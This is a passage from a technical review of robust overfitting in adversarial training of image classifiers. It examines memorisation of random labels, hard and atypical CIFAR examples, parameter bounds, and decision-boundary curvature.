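The gradient of $\mathcal{J}$ is the gradient at the worst point in the ball. That point lies within ε of the clean picture, so its gradient differs from the one at the clean picture by at most εK. This difference can arise at both $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, which gives 2εK. A tiny parameter update brings the first term on the right close to zero but leaves 2εK unchanged, so the gradient of PGD-AT may still jump.

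A classifier with one parameter can produce such a jump. Let the input be a single number *x*, the score θ*x* and the loss $\log(1 + e^{-\theta x})$, and train on *x* = 1 with a budget of 0.5. The worst point is 0.5 when θ is just above zero and 1.5 when θ is just below, which gives gradients of about −0.25 and −0.75. The clean gradient is about −0.5 on both sides. Here *K* is ½, so the jump of 0.5 is the full 2εK. TRADES avoids the jump because at θ = 0 the classifier gives both classes equal probability at every input, so the penalty for changed predictions and its gradient are both zero, and the total gradient stays at −0.5.

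The theorem alone does not explain the failure, because it sets an upper limit on the change but does not guarantee a jump. A similar inequality holds for TRADES with a different constant, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot compare the two constants. The inequality also does not depend on whether the labels are random, yet PGD-AT converges on true labels.

Their measurements are stronger evidence. When they moved the parameters slightly from their starting values in a random direction, the gradient of PGD-AT changed abruptly, while those of TRADES and the clean loss changed smoothly. The PGD-AT gradients for the same data were also less similar in direction from one epoch to the next. In TRADES, the clean term dominated the gradient at first. For about 25 epochs, the network learned the random labels of the clean images with no gain in robust accuracy, and only later extended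 those labels to the perturbation balls around the images.

A further comparison suggests why true labels make a difference. Dong and colleagues randomised 80% of the labels, enough to make PGD-AT fail, and compared the gradients from 100 correctly labelled pictures with those from 100 wrongly labelled ones. In ordinary training, the correctly labelled pictures had larger gradients at first, which let the network learn from them. In PGD-AT, the two groups had gradients of almost equal size. Dong and colleagues conclude that the unstable gradients from wrong labels overwhelmed the useful ones.

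If this diagnosis is right, PGD-AT should succeed when the network can fit the clean pictures first. They therefore trained with a mixture of the two losses:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big\{ (1-\gamma)\, \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \gamma \max_{x_i' \in \mathcal{S}(x_i)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i'), y_i\big) \Big\}$$

The weight γ rises gradually from 0 to 1 during training, and at 1 the objective is identical to that of PGD-AT. With this change, the network fitted the random labels. A network can therefore satisfy the PGD-AT objective on random labels, but PGD-AT does not find such a solution from a random start.

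### Regularisers reduce robust memorisation

Regularisers are changes to training that discourage overfitting. Dong and colleagues trained TRADES networks with three of them: data augmentation (random crops and mirror images), weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (switching off random units during training).

| Labels | Regularisers | Clean training accuracy | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy |
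|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | None | 99.7% | 99.7% | 37.5% |
| True | Augmentation and weight decay | 99.5% | 97.3% | 49.2% |
| Random | None | 99.8% | 99.6% | 0.2% |
| Random | Weight decay | 99.8% | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| Random | Dropout | 99.2% | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Random | Augmentation | 99.4% | 86.1% | 0.2% |
| Random | Weight decay and dropout | 99.4% | 81.6% | 0.2% |
| Random | Augmentation and weight decay | 99.3% | 69.6% | 0.2% |

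They conclude that regularisers do not significantly affect a network's ability to memorise adversarial examples. That holds for clean pictures, where accuracy never fell below 99%, but it poorly describes robust memorisation, which fell by 30 points with augmentation and weight decay together. Augmentation makes the task larger because the network must fit a ball around each shifted or mirrored copy of a picture. With true labels, the same two regularisers lowered robust training accuracy by only about two points. Memorising perturbed pictures is thus much harder under common training settings than one would expect from the figure of nearly 100%, although longer training might have closed some of the gap.

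Memorisation also need not permanently reduce test accuracy. Dong and colleagues took a network trained with TRADES on random labels and continued training it on true labels. With plain gradient descent, it ended with lower test accuracy than a network that started from random weights. When they added augmentation, weight decay and momentum (which carries part of each update over to the next), both networks reached nearly the same test accuracy.

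### Complexity measures and the generalisation gap

Without regularisers, networks of identical size reached 37.5% robust test accuracy on true labels and about 0.2% on random ones, so capacity alone cannot determine how well a network generalises. Researchers have looked instead for a measure of the trained network's complexity, on the expectation that networks with lower complexity will have smaller gaps between training and test accuracy. Dong and colleagues tested four such measures on adversarially trained networks, some with true and some with random labels:

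- The spectral norm measure multiplies together the most that each layer's weights can stretch a signal, and divides by the margin, which reflects how far the correct class's score exceeds the others.
- The ℓ1 norm measure adds up the ℓ1 norms of the layers' weights and divides by the same margin.
- Input-loss curvature is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the picture. It measures how sharply the loss curves as the picture changes.
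- Flatness in weight space measures how little the adversarial loss changes when the weights move in a random direction.

The first three measures did not track the robust generalisation gap. By these measures, networks trained on random labels could even be less complex than networks trained on true labels, although their gap was larger in the TRADES experiments above (69 to 99 points, compared with 48 to 62). Flatness in weight space tracked the gap more reliably.

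This result removes the simplest argument for the third link, which is that added complexity of any kind makes a network less robust on new data. The link could still hold, because none of the four quantities measures the decision boundary. The spectral norm is related to how fast the class scores can change, and the ℓ1 norm is related only to the size of the weights. Input-loss curvature comes closest, but it describes the loss around a picture. A network that has robustly memorised random labels gives nearly the same prediction throughout each training ball, so its loss could be flat there while the boundary twists through the space between the balls.

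The only measure that did well in the comparison describes the weights, and a network could become more sensitive to changes in its weights without its boundary becoming more bent. Anyone defending the third link therefore has to name a measure of the boundary itself and show that it rises with the gap. The comparison also used separate networks rather than following one network through training.

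### How many parameters robust memorisation needs

Theory can also address how large a network must be to memorise any dataset of a given size, a more general question than whether one network can memorise CIFAR-10. For ordinary memorisation, √*N* parameters are necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors, for a ReLU network to fit any labelling of *N* distinct points, not counting the weights that connect the network to its input. The known construction turns each input into a single number and then computes the label from that number.

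Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, worked out how the count changes when the network has to give the right label throughout a ball around each point. The budget matters only in relation to the distance between the classes, so they use the robustness ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\varepsilon}{\tfrac{1}{2}\min_{y_i \ne y_j} \|x_i - x_j\|_2}$$

At ρ = 0 the task is ordinary memorisation, and at ρ = 1 the closest balls of opposite classes touch. One of the ℓ2 budgets that Dong and colleagues used was 128/255. For CIFAR-10 with its true labels, dividing that budget by Kienitz and colleagues' half-distance of 1.375 gives a ρ of about 0.37.

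The bounds below are for *N* points in *d* dimensions and omit constants and logarithmic factors. The networks in both columns also need about *d* parameters for the connections to the input.

| Robustness ratio | Parameters needed | Parameters that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary memorisation) | √*N* | √*N* |
| Up to 1/(5*N*√*d*) | √*N* | √*N* |
| From there to 1/(5√*d*) | √*N* | *N* *d*^(1/4) ρ^(1/2) |
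| From there to 1 | ρ² min(*N*, *d*) *d* + min(1/√(1−ρ²), √*d*) √*N* | *N* *d*² ρ⁴ |

The lower bound in the last row applies at every ratio, but below about 1/√*d* it reduces to the simpler expressions above. Its first term comes from a small dataset with one class at the origin and the other at the *d* points one unit along each axis. Each unit in the network's first layer responds to one direction in the input, so a first layer with *m* units cannot detect changes in the remaining *d* − *m* directions. If such a change can move a point from one class's ball into the other's, the network gives both points the same label, so one label is wrong. Kim and colleagues show that this happens whenever *m* is less than ρ²*d*. Since each unit has *d* weights, the first layer alone needs about ρ²*d*² parameters.

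For the same dataset, at least, robust memorisation requires both a larger network and a more complex boundary. A single flat plane separates the origin from the other points, but it passes within 1/(2√*d*) of them, so it is robust only up to a ratio of 1/√*d*. At that ratio, the bound on the first layer is one unit, which is all a flat boundary needs. Above it, the boundary has to bend and the number of units has to grow. One boundary that works at every ratio below 1 has *d* flat pieces, each cutting off the point on one axis.

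The upper bound comes from a construction that first projects the data into fewer dimensions. Projection to *m* dimensions can shrink the distances between points by a factor of about √(*m*/*d*), but the balls keep their radius. They stay apart as long as

$$\rho \le \tfrac{2}{5}\sqrt{m/d}$$

so *m* has to grow in proportion to ρ²*d*. At a ratio of 0.1, for instance, 192 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions would meet this condition. The network's width is proportional to *m*, so each layer has about *m*² weights, and the construction uses about *N* layers. Multiplying these gives *N* *d*² ρ⁴. The earlier construction by Yu, Gao and Zhang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks*, uses about *N* *d*² parameters at every ratio.

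For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, with *N* = 50,000 and *d* = 3,072, √*N* is about 224. At a ratio of 0.5, the lower bound is

$$(0.25 \times 3072 + 1) \times 3072 + 1.15 \times 224 \approx 2.4 \text{ million}$$

and the upper bound is

$$50{,}000 \times 3072^2 \times 0.5^4 \approx 29 \text{ billion}$$

These figures give only the scale, because they omit the constants and logarithms. The table adds the input connections to the first row.

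| Robustness ratio | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,300 | 3,300 |
| 0.1 | 98,000 | 47 million |
| 0.5 | 2.4 million | 29 billion |
| 0.9 | 7.6 million | 310 billion |

Robustness at a ratio of 0.5 therefore raises the lower bound on parameters roughly 700-fold, but the upper bound is another 12,000 times higher. At large ratios, the bounds differ by a factor of about *N*ρ² when the dataset has more points than dimensions. Kim and colleagues report that the bounds match, up to logarithmic factors, when there are about as many dimensions as points, or more. CIFAR-10 has about 16 training pictures per dimension, so it falls in the range where the true requirement is unknown. WRN-28-10 has about 36 million parameters, between the bounds at a ratio of 0.5. This comparison is loose because the bounds are for fully connected networks and cover the worst possible dataset, while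 WRN-28-10 reuses its weights across each picture.

The table of bounds also does not show that, in the middle range between 1/(5*N*√*d*) and 1/(5√*d*), the construction may misclassify a small share of the points in each ball. Kim and colleagues can make that share as small as they like, but they measure it on randomly drawn points, whereas an attacker searches for the misclassified ones. Adding units that switch abruptly from 0 to 1 removes the error.

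The bounds so far use the ℓ2 norm, whereas most experiments use ℓ∞. The lower bound on the first layer's width also holds in ℓ∞, and above a ratio of 0.5 it rises to *d* units when the dataset has more points than dimensions. For CIFAR-10, that means at least 9.4 million weights in the first layer of a fully connected network. Kim and colleagues' upper bounds in ℓ∞ apply only up to a ratio of 1/√*d*, which is about 0.018 for CIFAR-10.

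Width matters as well as the total count. Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025) prove in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* that a network narrower than the input needs a width that grows with the logarithm of *N* to memorise every dataset at a fixed ratio. If the width stays constant, the radius the network can guarantee shrinks as the dataset grows. The smallest networks for ordinary memorisation have a constant width of 12, so they cannot be optimally robust on very large datasets. With the constant in the proof, this limit takes effect only above about 10²² points.

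### What training finds

The upper bounds show that suitable weights exist, and the lower bounds rule out networks that are too small, however they are trained. Neither shows whether training would reach those weights. Kim and colleagues choose the weights by hand, and at large ratios their construction needs about one layer per training image. Dong and colleagues instead trained a 28-layer network with gradient descent.

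Even when suitable weights exist, finding them can be intractable in the worst case. Yu and colleagues prove that computing robustly memorising networks with certain simple structures is NP-hard, so no fast method can succeed on every dataset unless P = NP. TRADES succeeds with a large network on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images, so they are not such a case. PGD-AT fails on the same task, which shows that training can miss a solution within the network's capacity.

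When Dong and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the generalisation gap widened steadily with the share of random labels, up to the share at which training failed. In each run that converged, test accuracy peaked before the network had fitted the wrong labels. The network first learned patterns that held for new pictures, then memorised the exceptions.

The accuracy curves in robust overfitting resemble those from training with wrong labels, although every label is correct. This fits Dong and colleagues' view that some correct labels act like wrong ones under attack. But the curves do not show which images the network memorises late in training.

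## Which training examples are memorised, and when

To find out which images a network memorises late in training, researchers rank the training images by difficulty, which they can measure in a single run, and track the easy and hard ones separately. Feldman's memorisation score, computed with robust accuracy, would be ideal, but it requires thousands of training runs, and each adversarial run takes several times as much computation as an ordinary one.

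### Scoring difficulty

Lee and colleagues mainly use the accumulated 0-1 loss, which counts the epochs in which the network misclassifies an image. After 90 epochs, an image that the network got wrong in 60 of them has a score of 60. The 2026 version of their study is a late posting of an article they submitted to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in December 2022 and published there in February 2025.

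They also use the EL2N score, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the label:

$$\text{EL2N}(x, y) = \mathbb{E}\,\|p(x) - y\|_2$$

Here *p(x)* is the list of class probabilities, *y* is the one-hot label and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over networks. With ten classes, a confident correct prediction scores 0, equal probabilities for all classes score 0.95, and a confident wrong prediction scores 1.41. The score approximates the size of the loss gradient, which determines how much an example changes the network's weights.

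Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, instead averaged each image's adversarial loss over all epochs and converted the average to a rank between 0 (easiest) and 1 (hardest). They found that the ranking depends on the images and the attack, but hardly on the architecture or the length of training. The Kendall rank correlation of 0.85 that Dong and colleagues measured between two networks' adversarial losses is consistent with this. It means that the two networks put about 92% of pairs of images in the same order. The result was similar for two networks with different architectures.

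An example's difficulty is largely a property of the dataset. The easiest aeroplanes in Liu and colleagues' ranking look much alike, while the hardest are varied, and some of those are ambiguous or mislabelled. Difficulty also differs between classes. In Lee and colleagues' ranking of CIFAR-10, the harder classes are bird, cat, deer, dog and frog.

A difficult image is not necessarily memorised, because the network may never fit it, or may fit it late but would have done so even without training on it. Linking difficulty to memorisation requires further experiments.

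### Why an attack makes hard examples harder

Lee and colleagues use a simple classifier to explain why perturbations affect some examples more than others. Its probability for class +1 is $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and the weight vector *w* has length 1. The boundary is flat, and $w \cdot x + b$ is the signed distance from it. Take two examples of class +1 on the correct side, a hard one $x_1$ at distance $d_1$ and an easy one $x_2$ at a larger distance $d_2$. The size of an example's loss gradient with respect to the weights is

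$$\|\nabla_w \mathcal{L}(x)\| = \big(1 - \sigma(w \cdot x + b)\big)\,\|x\|$$

so an example pulls harder on the weights when the classifier is less sure of it. The attacker moves both examples a distance ε towards the boundary. Let $\mathcal{D}_{\text{std}}$ be the hard example's gradient size minus the easy one's without an attack, and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{adv}}$ the same difference with one. Their Theorem 2 is

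$$0 < \varepsilon < \frac{d_1 + d_2}{2} \;\Longrightarrow\; \mathcal{D}_{\text{std}} < \mathcal{D}_{\text{adv}}$$

provided that the easy example has the smaller gradient in both cases. In words, an attack widens the difference in difficulty between an example near the boundary and one far from it. The proof treats all inputs as having about the same length, which leaves only the logistic function to compare. That function is steepest at the boundary and almost flat far away, so the same shift changes the nearer example's gradient more.

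For example, suppose the hard example is at distance 1, the easy one is at distance 5, and ε is 1. Leaving out the common factor ‖*x*‖, the hard example's gradient rises from 0.27 to 0.50 and the easy one's from 0.007 to 0.018, so the difference grows from 0.26 to 0.48. With a larger ε, the difference would keep growing until ε reached 3, the midpoint of the two distances, and then shrink as the easy example also came close to the boundary.

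The theorem concerns absolute differences, but the easy example's gradient grew by a larger factor, 2.7 compared with 1.9. The theorem also assumes that the hard example is on the correct side of the boundary, whereas the images with the highest accumulated 0-1 loss are the ones the network gets wrong for most of training. An example far on the wrong side already has nearly the largest possible gradient, so an attack can add little to it. Because the theorem assumes a fixed classifier, it does not show what training does with the hard examples.

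Measurements on real networks show the predicted pattern. Lee and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and computed the average EL2N score of the 10,000 easiest and 10,000 hardest training images after the learning-rate cut. The easy images had low scores at every budget, while the hard images' scores rose sharply as the budget grew.

### When the network fits hard examples

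Lee and colleagues then followed both groups through 200 epochs of PGD-AT with the wide network WRN-28-10. When the learning rate was first cut, at epoch 100, robust training accuracy on the 10,000 hardest images began to climb and robust test accuracy began to fall rapidly. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest images did not change. The rise on hard images and the fall on test images were steeper with larger budgets. In ordinary training, test accuracy dipped only slightly after the cut.

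Liu and colleagues found the same order of events with a ResNet-18. They divided the CIFAR-10 training set into ten groups by difficulty and tracked the average adversarial loss of four of them. The easiest group's loss fell first. Late in training, the harder groups' losses fell fastest, while robust test error rose. The network's last hidden layer also responded strongly to easy images early in training and to hard images only late.

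The timing matches what the memorisation hypothesis predicts, but it is weak evidence of a cause. The network has already fitted the easy images by epoch 100, so any later learning will appear mainly as progress on the hard ones. The learning-rate cut could also trigger two separate processes at once. Testing the hypothesis requires changing which images the network trains on.

### Leaving hard examples out

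To test memorisation directly, Lee and colleagues trained one network on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and another on all but the 5,000 hardest, then measured both networks' robust accuracy on those 5,000. The first reached up to 100% and the second about 0%. When they repeated the test with the 5,000 easiest images, the network trained without them still classified many of them correctly under attack.

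This applies Feldman's comparison to a whole group of images instead of one at a time. Two features of the design sharpen the contrast between the networks. First, some hard images may resemble other hard images, so removing all 5,000 also removes examples that could have helped the second network classify them. Second, the selected images are ones that a network misclassifies for much of training, so a network that never saw them would be expected to get them wrong. The first network's near-perfect accuracy is therefore more informative. It shows that the network eventually fits these images throughout their perturbation balls, as far as the attack can detect, even though training on the other 45,000 images barely helps it classify them.

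Memorisation must also extend well beyond the hardest tenth of the training set, or 5,000 images, if Lee and colleagues' networks are at all similar to Dong and colleagues'. Dong and colleagues' regularised TRADES run with true labels had a robust generalisation gap of 48 points. Treated as an average memorisation score, that gap is equivalent to fully memorising about 24,000 images.

Training on hard images alone gave an even more striking result:

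| Training images | Budget in training | Clean test accuracy | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | None | 78.46% | – |
| 10,000 hardest | None | 77.60% | – |
| 10,000 easiest | 4/255 | 69.65% | 51.51% |
| 10,000 hardest | 4/255 | 32.17% | 9.04% |
| 10,000 easiest | 8/255 | 61.63% | 39.56% |
| 10,000 hardest | 8/255 | 19.92% | 8.68% |

Without an attack, training on the hard images works almost as well as training on the easy ones. With an attack budget of 8/255, training on the hard images gives a robust accuracy below the 10% that a network would get by assigning every image to the same class. Accuracy can fall this low because an attacker can make a network that has learnt fragile patterns misclassify images it would otherwise get right, but can't change the answer of a network that always predicts the same class.

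The unequal mix of classes is probably not the main cause of this failure, though it could explain part of it, since the hard set contains relatively few images of the easy classes. When Liu and colleagues used the 1,000 hardest images from each class, PGD-AT still did little better than chance on the test set, even with 600 epochs or a different optimiser. With the easiest 1,000 from each class, robust overfitting did not occur.

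### Removing hard examples, or randomising their labels

If memorising hard images harms robustness, removing them should improve it. Lee and colleagues trained on the full CIFAR-10 set until epoch 90 and then continued with 10,000 images removed. At the best checkpoint, removing the hardest images raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%, and removing the easiest lowered it to 49.71%. Clean accuracy fell from 87.19% to 84.70% without the hardest images and was almost unchanged, at 87.27%, without the easiest. Hard images therefore improve accuracy on unperturbed test images, as Feldman and Zhang found for memorised images in ordinary training.

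The gain is small and depends on the setting. Removing more than about 20% of the images made robust accuracy decline again. At a budget of 2/255, removing the hardest 10% lowered robust accuracy from 83.04% to 82.70%.

Lee and colleagues trained networks with TRADES after removing the hardest 10% of CIFAR-10, as ranked by four difficulty scores. Robust accuracy rose by 0.2 to 0.6 points when they ignored class, but changed by no more than about 0.1 points in either direction when they removed 500 images from every class. They argue that some classes are harder, so equal quotas keep many harmful images and discard harmless ones. Alternatively, removing mostly animal images may produce the gain by shifting the network towards the easier classes. Measuring robust accuracy by class in the networks trained on the pruned data would help to distinguish these explanations.

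The class quotas may also explain a disagreement with Liu and colleagues, who found that adding harder images to the training set improved the best robust accuracy if they stopped training early. Their subsets had equal numbers of images from each class. They also trained on the smaller sets from the start, whereas Lee and colleagues removed images only after 90 epochs.

A later checkpoint gives a different view of how much the hardest images matter. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues either removed the 5,000 hardest images or gave them random labels from the beginning, and measured accuracy at the end of training:

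| The 5,000 hardest images | Clean accuracy, PGD-AT | Robust accuracy, PGD-AT | Robust accuracy, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 86.82% | 46.07% | 46.69% |
| Random labels | 82.31% | 45.67% | 46.15% |
| Removed | 85.99% | 48.81% | 48.78% |

Removing the hardest tenth of the images raised the final robust accuracy of PGD-AT by 2.7 points. This closed about half the gap to the best checkpoint's 51.80% in the earlier experiment, although the two runs may have differed in length. Much of the late decline therefore seems to remain without these images.

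The labels of hard images seem to carry little useful information about robustness. Randomising all 5,000 of them (middle row) lowered robust accuracy by only 0.4 points, while randomising the labels of 5,000 easy images lowered it throughout training. The true labels of the hard images do matter for clean accuracy, which fell by 4.5 points without them. Lee and colleagues suppose that the network relies on the same fragile features whether these labels are true or random. On this account, wrong labels teach the network to use those features wrongly, which lowers clean accuracy, but an attacker could exploit the features even when the labels are correct.

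Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about which images cause the decline. They trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and excluded images according to their current adversarial loss. Robust overfitting still occurred when they excluded high-loss images from about epoch 100, but excluding low-loss images from the beginning eliminated it. They argue that as the network grows more robust, the attacks on some images become too weak to be useful for training, and that further training on these images does harm.

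The two sets of results conflict less than they first appear to. Yu, Han and colleagues separated images whose loss was already low before the learning-rate cut from those whose loss became low afterwards, and found that the second group was mainly responsible for the decline. The network has only just fitted these images, so they may well be the ones it is memorising. A rule that excludes an image whenever its loss is low also prevents the network from fitting any image closely, so it would block memorisation whichever images caused the decline. Excluding the images with the highest losses, by contrast, leaves thousands of moderately hard images to memorise. The simple version of the hypothesis, in which the few hardest images cause the whole decline, is inconsistent with these results.

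### A model with a memorisation feature

Lee and colleagues also built a mathematical model in which hard examples reduce robustness. Each input has *d* + 2 coordinates, and its label *y* is +1 or −1. The table gives the average value of each coordinate. Coordinates with a non-zero average vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 1.

| Coordinate | Normal example | Hard example in training | Unseen hard example |
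|---|---|---|---|
| Robust feature, $x_0$ | η*y* | 0 | 0 |
| Non-robust features, $x_1$ to $x_d$ | βη*y* | βη*y* | βη*y* |
| Memorisation feature, $x_{d+1}$ | 0 | η*y* | βη*y* |

The constant β is between 0 and 1, and the attack budget ε is between βη and η. An attacker can therefore reverse the average of a non-robust feature but only weaken a robust one. The memorisation feature is strong enough to resist the attack on training images but not on new ones.

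An adversarially trained linear classifier gives the non-robust features no weight. With *m* normal and *n* hard training examples, it weights the robust and memorisation features in the ratio *m* to *n*. From this, Lee and colleagues derive two theorems about what happens as *n* grows:

- On normal test examples, both clean and robust accuracy fall (Theorem 6).
- On hard test examples, clean accuracy rises and robust accuracy falls (Theorem 7).

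Overall clean accuracy also rises when normal examples sufficiently outnumber hard ones. The model thus reproduces the pattern in the pruning experiment, where hard images improved clean accuracy but reduced robust accuracy.

Much of the conclusion follows directly from the model's assumptions. By definition, hard examples have no robust feature, and the memorisation feature changes from robust in training to non-robust in testing. The memorisation feature is also a single coordinate with the same relation to the label in every hard example. Memorising an image in Feldman's sense requires something particular to that image, so the coordinate behaves more like a clue that the training images share and new images mostly lack.

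Lee and colleagues argue by elimination that hard images contain another kind of feature, besides robust and non-robust ones. A network trained on the rest of the dataset classifies none of these images correctly under attack, so they infer that the images lack robust features. A network trained on the images themselves can classify them correctly under attack, which they argue would be impossible if the images had only non-robust features. The argument is sound, but it mostly restates the finding that the network memorises these images.

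Another weakness of the proofs is that they assume the classifier has a fixed, nonzero bias *b*. If *b* = 0, none of the accuracies in the two theorems changes with *n*. The two classes are mirror images and equally common, so there is no reason for the bias to be nonzero.

A small change would repair Theorem 6 for robust accuracy. Lee and colleagues let the attacker move the robust feature of a normal test example but not its memorisation feature, which stays at 0. If the attacker may move both, robust accuracy on normal examples with zero bias becomes

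$$\Phi\!\left(\eta - \varepsilon - \frac{n}{m}\,\varepsilon\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With η = 2 and ε = 1, this falls from 84% with no hard examples to 77% when they make up a fifth of the training set. Memorisation then does harm for a clear reason, which is that the classifier has learnt to respond to a direction that carries no information about normal examples but that an attacker can use.

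Liu and colleagues obtain a similar result without a memorisation feature. In their model, the two classes are clouds of points around opposite centres, and hard examples come from clouds whose centres are closer together. They prove that a linear classifier has a higher robust test error after training on harder examples. They also prove that adversarial training in this model gives the same boundary direction as ordinary training. The model therefore explains why hard data make a worse training set, but not why fitting them does so much more harm in adversarial training than in ordinary training.

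### One-hot labels as noise

Dong and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to one-hot labels, which they consider too confident for perturbed images near the boundary. They think the network memorises these labels late in training, as it would memorise real labelling errors. Yu, Han and colleagues trained networks with perturbation budgets from 0 to 10/255 and confirmed that robust overfitting does not occur when the budget is small. This fits Dong and colleagues' view, because a smaller perturbation ball contains fewer ambiguous points. Independently trained networks also agree about which images are hard, which fits because an unsuitable label should cause trouble for every network.

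Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, turned the argument into a theorem. They suppose that every image has a true distribution over labels, which a perturbation can change, while adversarial training keeps the old label. Suppose, for instance, that perturbation lowers the true probability of the assigned class from 1 to 0.9 for every image. By their definition, this is equivalent to having about 10% wrong labels. Their general bound on the share of wrong labels $p_e$ among *N* perturbed training images, which holds with probability 1 − δ, is

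$$p_e \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon}{4}\left(\frac{2\,(1-q)\,\sigma_m}{L} - \varepsilon\,\sigma_M\right) - \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here *q* is the average true probability of the assigned label on clean images, *L* is an upper bound on how fast that probability changes with the image, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are the probability's smallest and largest curvatures within the balls. For small budgets, the guaranteed noise grows with ε and with the ambiguity of the images, 1 − *q*.

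The bound may guarantee little for real photographs. If people would always agree on the labels, *q* is 1 and the right-hand side is negative, so the bound guarantees nothing. The theorem also requires $\sigma_m$ to be positive, so the probability must curve upwards in every direction throughout the ball. This cannot be true around an image where the probability peaks. And a perturbation of 8/255 rarely changes what a person sees, so the true label distribution may not change at all.

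Dong, Liu and Shang perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network, and then trained a second network on the fixed images in the ordinary way. At ε = 16/255, the second network's test error rose markedly late in training. Much larger Gaussian noise, at 80/255, did not have this effect, and neither did training on unperturbed images. Overfitting can therefore occur without an attack that adapts to the network during training, and a large change to the pixels is not enough to cause it. Dong, Liu and Shang also found that overfitting in adversarial training weakened when they selected images that an ensemble of networks classified with high confidence.

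They also trained much longer than usual, and the robust test error of a fairly large network, WRN-28-5, rose and then began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. Ordinary networks often show this second descent when many of their training labels are wrong. Wrong labels have another effect that resembles robust overfitting. When Sanyal and colleagues trained ordinary networks on partly mislabelled data, error under attack rose sharply with the share of wrong labels, while error on clean test images rose much more slowly.

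When Lee and colleagues gave the hardest tenth of the images random labels, robust accuracy barely changed. This makes it harder to argue that the true labels are only somewhat overconfident, since random labels should then be considerably worse. For these images, the true label would have to be about as misleading under attack as a random one. Dong and colleagues' remedy, temporal ensembling, makes the training targets less confident, as does Lee and colleagues' label smoothing, which is scaled to difficulty.

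### Rare but valid images

Some hard images are mislabelled or ambiguous, but others are correctly labelled but unusual. Feldman and Zhang found that memorising the unusual ones helps ordinary networks. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, asked whether it also helps adversarially trained networks. They selected images by memorisation score instead of difficulty. On CIFAR-100, about 40% of the training images score above 0.15 in ordinary training, and they call these images atypical. A test image counts as atypical if including a particular atypical training image in the training set makes a network noticeably more likely to classify the test image correctly.

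During 200 epochs of PGD-AT, a ResNet-18 learnt to classify nearly all the atypical training images correctly without an attack and about 80% of them with one. On atypical test images, clean accuracy gradually rose to about 40%, but robust accuracy stayed near 10% throughout. A larger network fitted nearly all the atypical training images even under attack, but did no better on the test images. Memorising a rare image therefore helped the network recognise similar ones, but did not make its predictions for them robust. Xu and colleagues suggest that robustness needs more examples than accuracy does, and a rare type of image may have only one or two in the training set.

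In adversarial training, atypical images also reduced accuracy on the rest of the test set. Xu and colleagues trained networks on all the typical images, with none, a fifth or all of the atypical ones added. Adding all of them lowered the ResNet-18's final clean accuracy on typical test images from 92% to 85%, and its robust accuracy from 52% to 44%. Ordinary training showed no such loss. The comparison can reveal harm more easily than benefit, because the typical test set excludes any image that an atypical training image noticeably helps. Even so, the amount of data does not easily explain the loss, since the less robust network had trained on more images.

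Xu and colleagues trace the harm to atypical images that resemble another class. In one of their examples, a network that memorises a plate that looks very like an apple may then confuse apples with plates. To support this, they measured how differently the network's last hidden layer represents typical images of different classes. The average cosine distance fell from 0.66 with no atypical images in training to 0.59 with all of them, so the classes were harder to tell apart. Atypical images that do not resemble another class may be harmless, and Xu and colleagues try to keep the benefit of learning them.

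The ResNet-18's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 27.4% to 21.9% between the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy and the later one with the best clean accuracy. On typical test images it fell from 59.0% to 51.0%, while on atypical ones it rose slightly, from 7.7% to 8.3%. The network thus lost robustness on typical images while it was learning atypical ones. But accuracy on typical images also declined slightly late in training when Xu and colleagues had removed every atypical image, so memorising atypical images can account for only part of the loss.

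## How adversarially trained boundaries compare with standard ones

Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training makes the decision boundary flatter. This may count against the memorisation hypothesis, depending on what they measured and where they measured it.

### Measuring how a boundary bends

Take an image of class *i* and some other class *j*, and let $F(x) = f_i(x) - f_j(x)$ be the difference between the two class scores. *F* is positive where the network prefers class *i*, and zero on the boundary between the two classes. Its gradient, ∇*F*, points straight across the boundary. The matrix *H* of second derivatives of *F* describes how that gradient changes from place to place, and so how the boundary turns. It also contains changes in the direction across the boundary, which have no effect on the boundary's shape. The shape operator *S* leaves them out:

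$$S = -\frac{P H P}{\|\nabla F\|}, \qquad P = I - \frac{\nabla F\, \nabla F^{\mathsf T}}{\|\nabla F\|^2}$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix, and *P* removes the part of any vector that is perpendicular to the boundary. Dividing by ‖∇*F*‖ cancels the scale of the scores, since doubling every score doubles both *H* and ∇*F* without moving the boundary. The eigenvalues of *S* for directions along the boundary are the principal curvatures, and their average is the mean curvature. In the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10, a boundary has 3,071 principal curvatures at every point.

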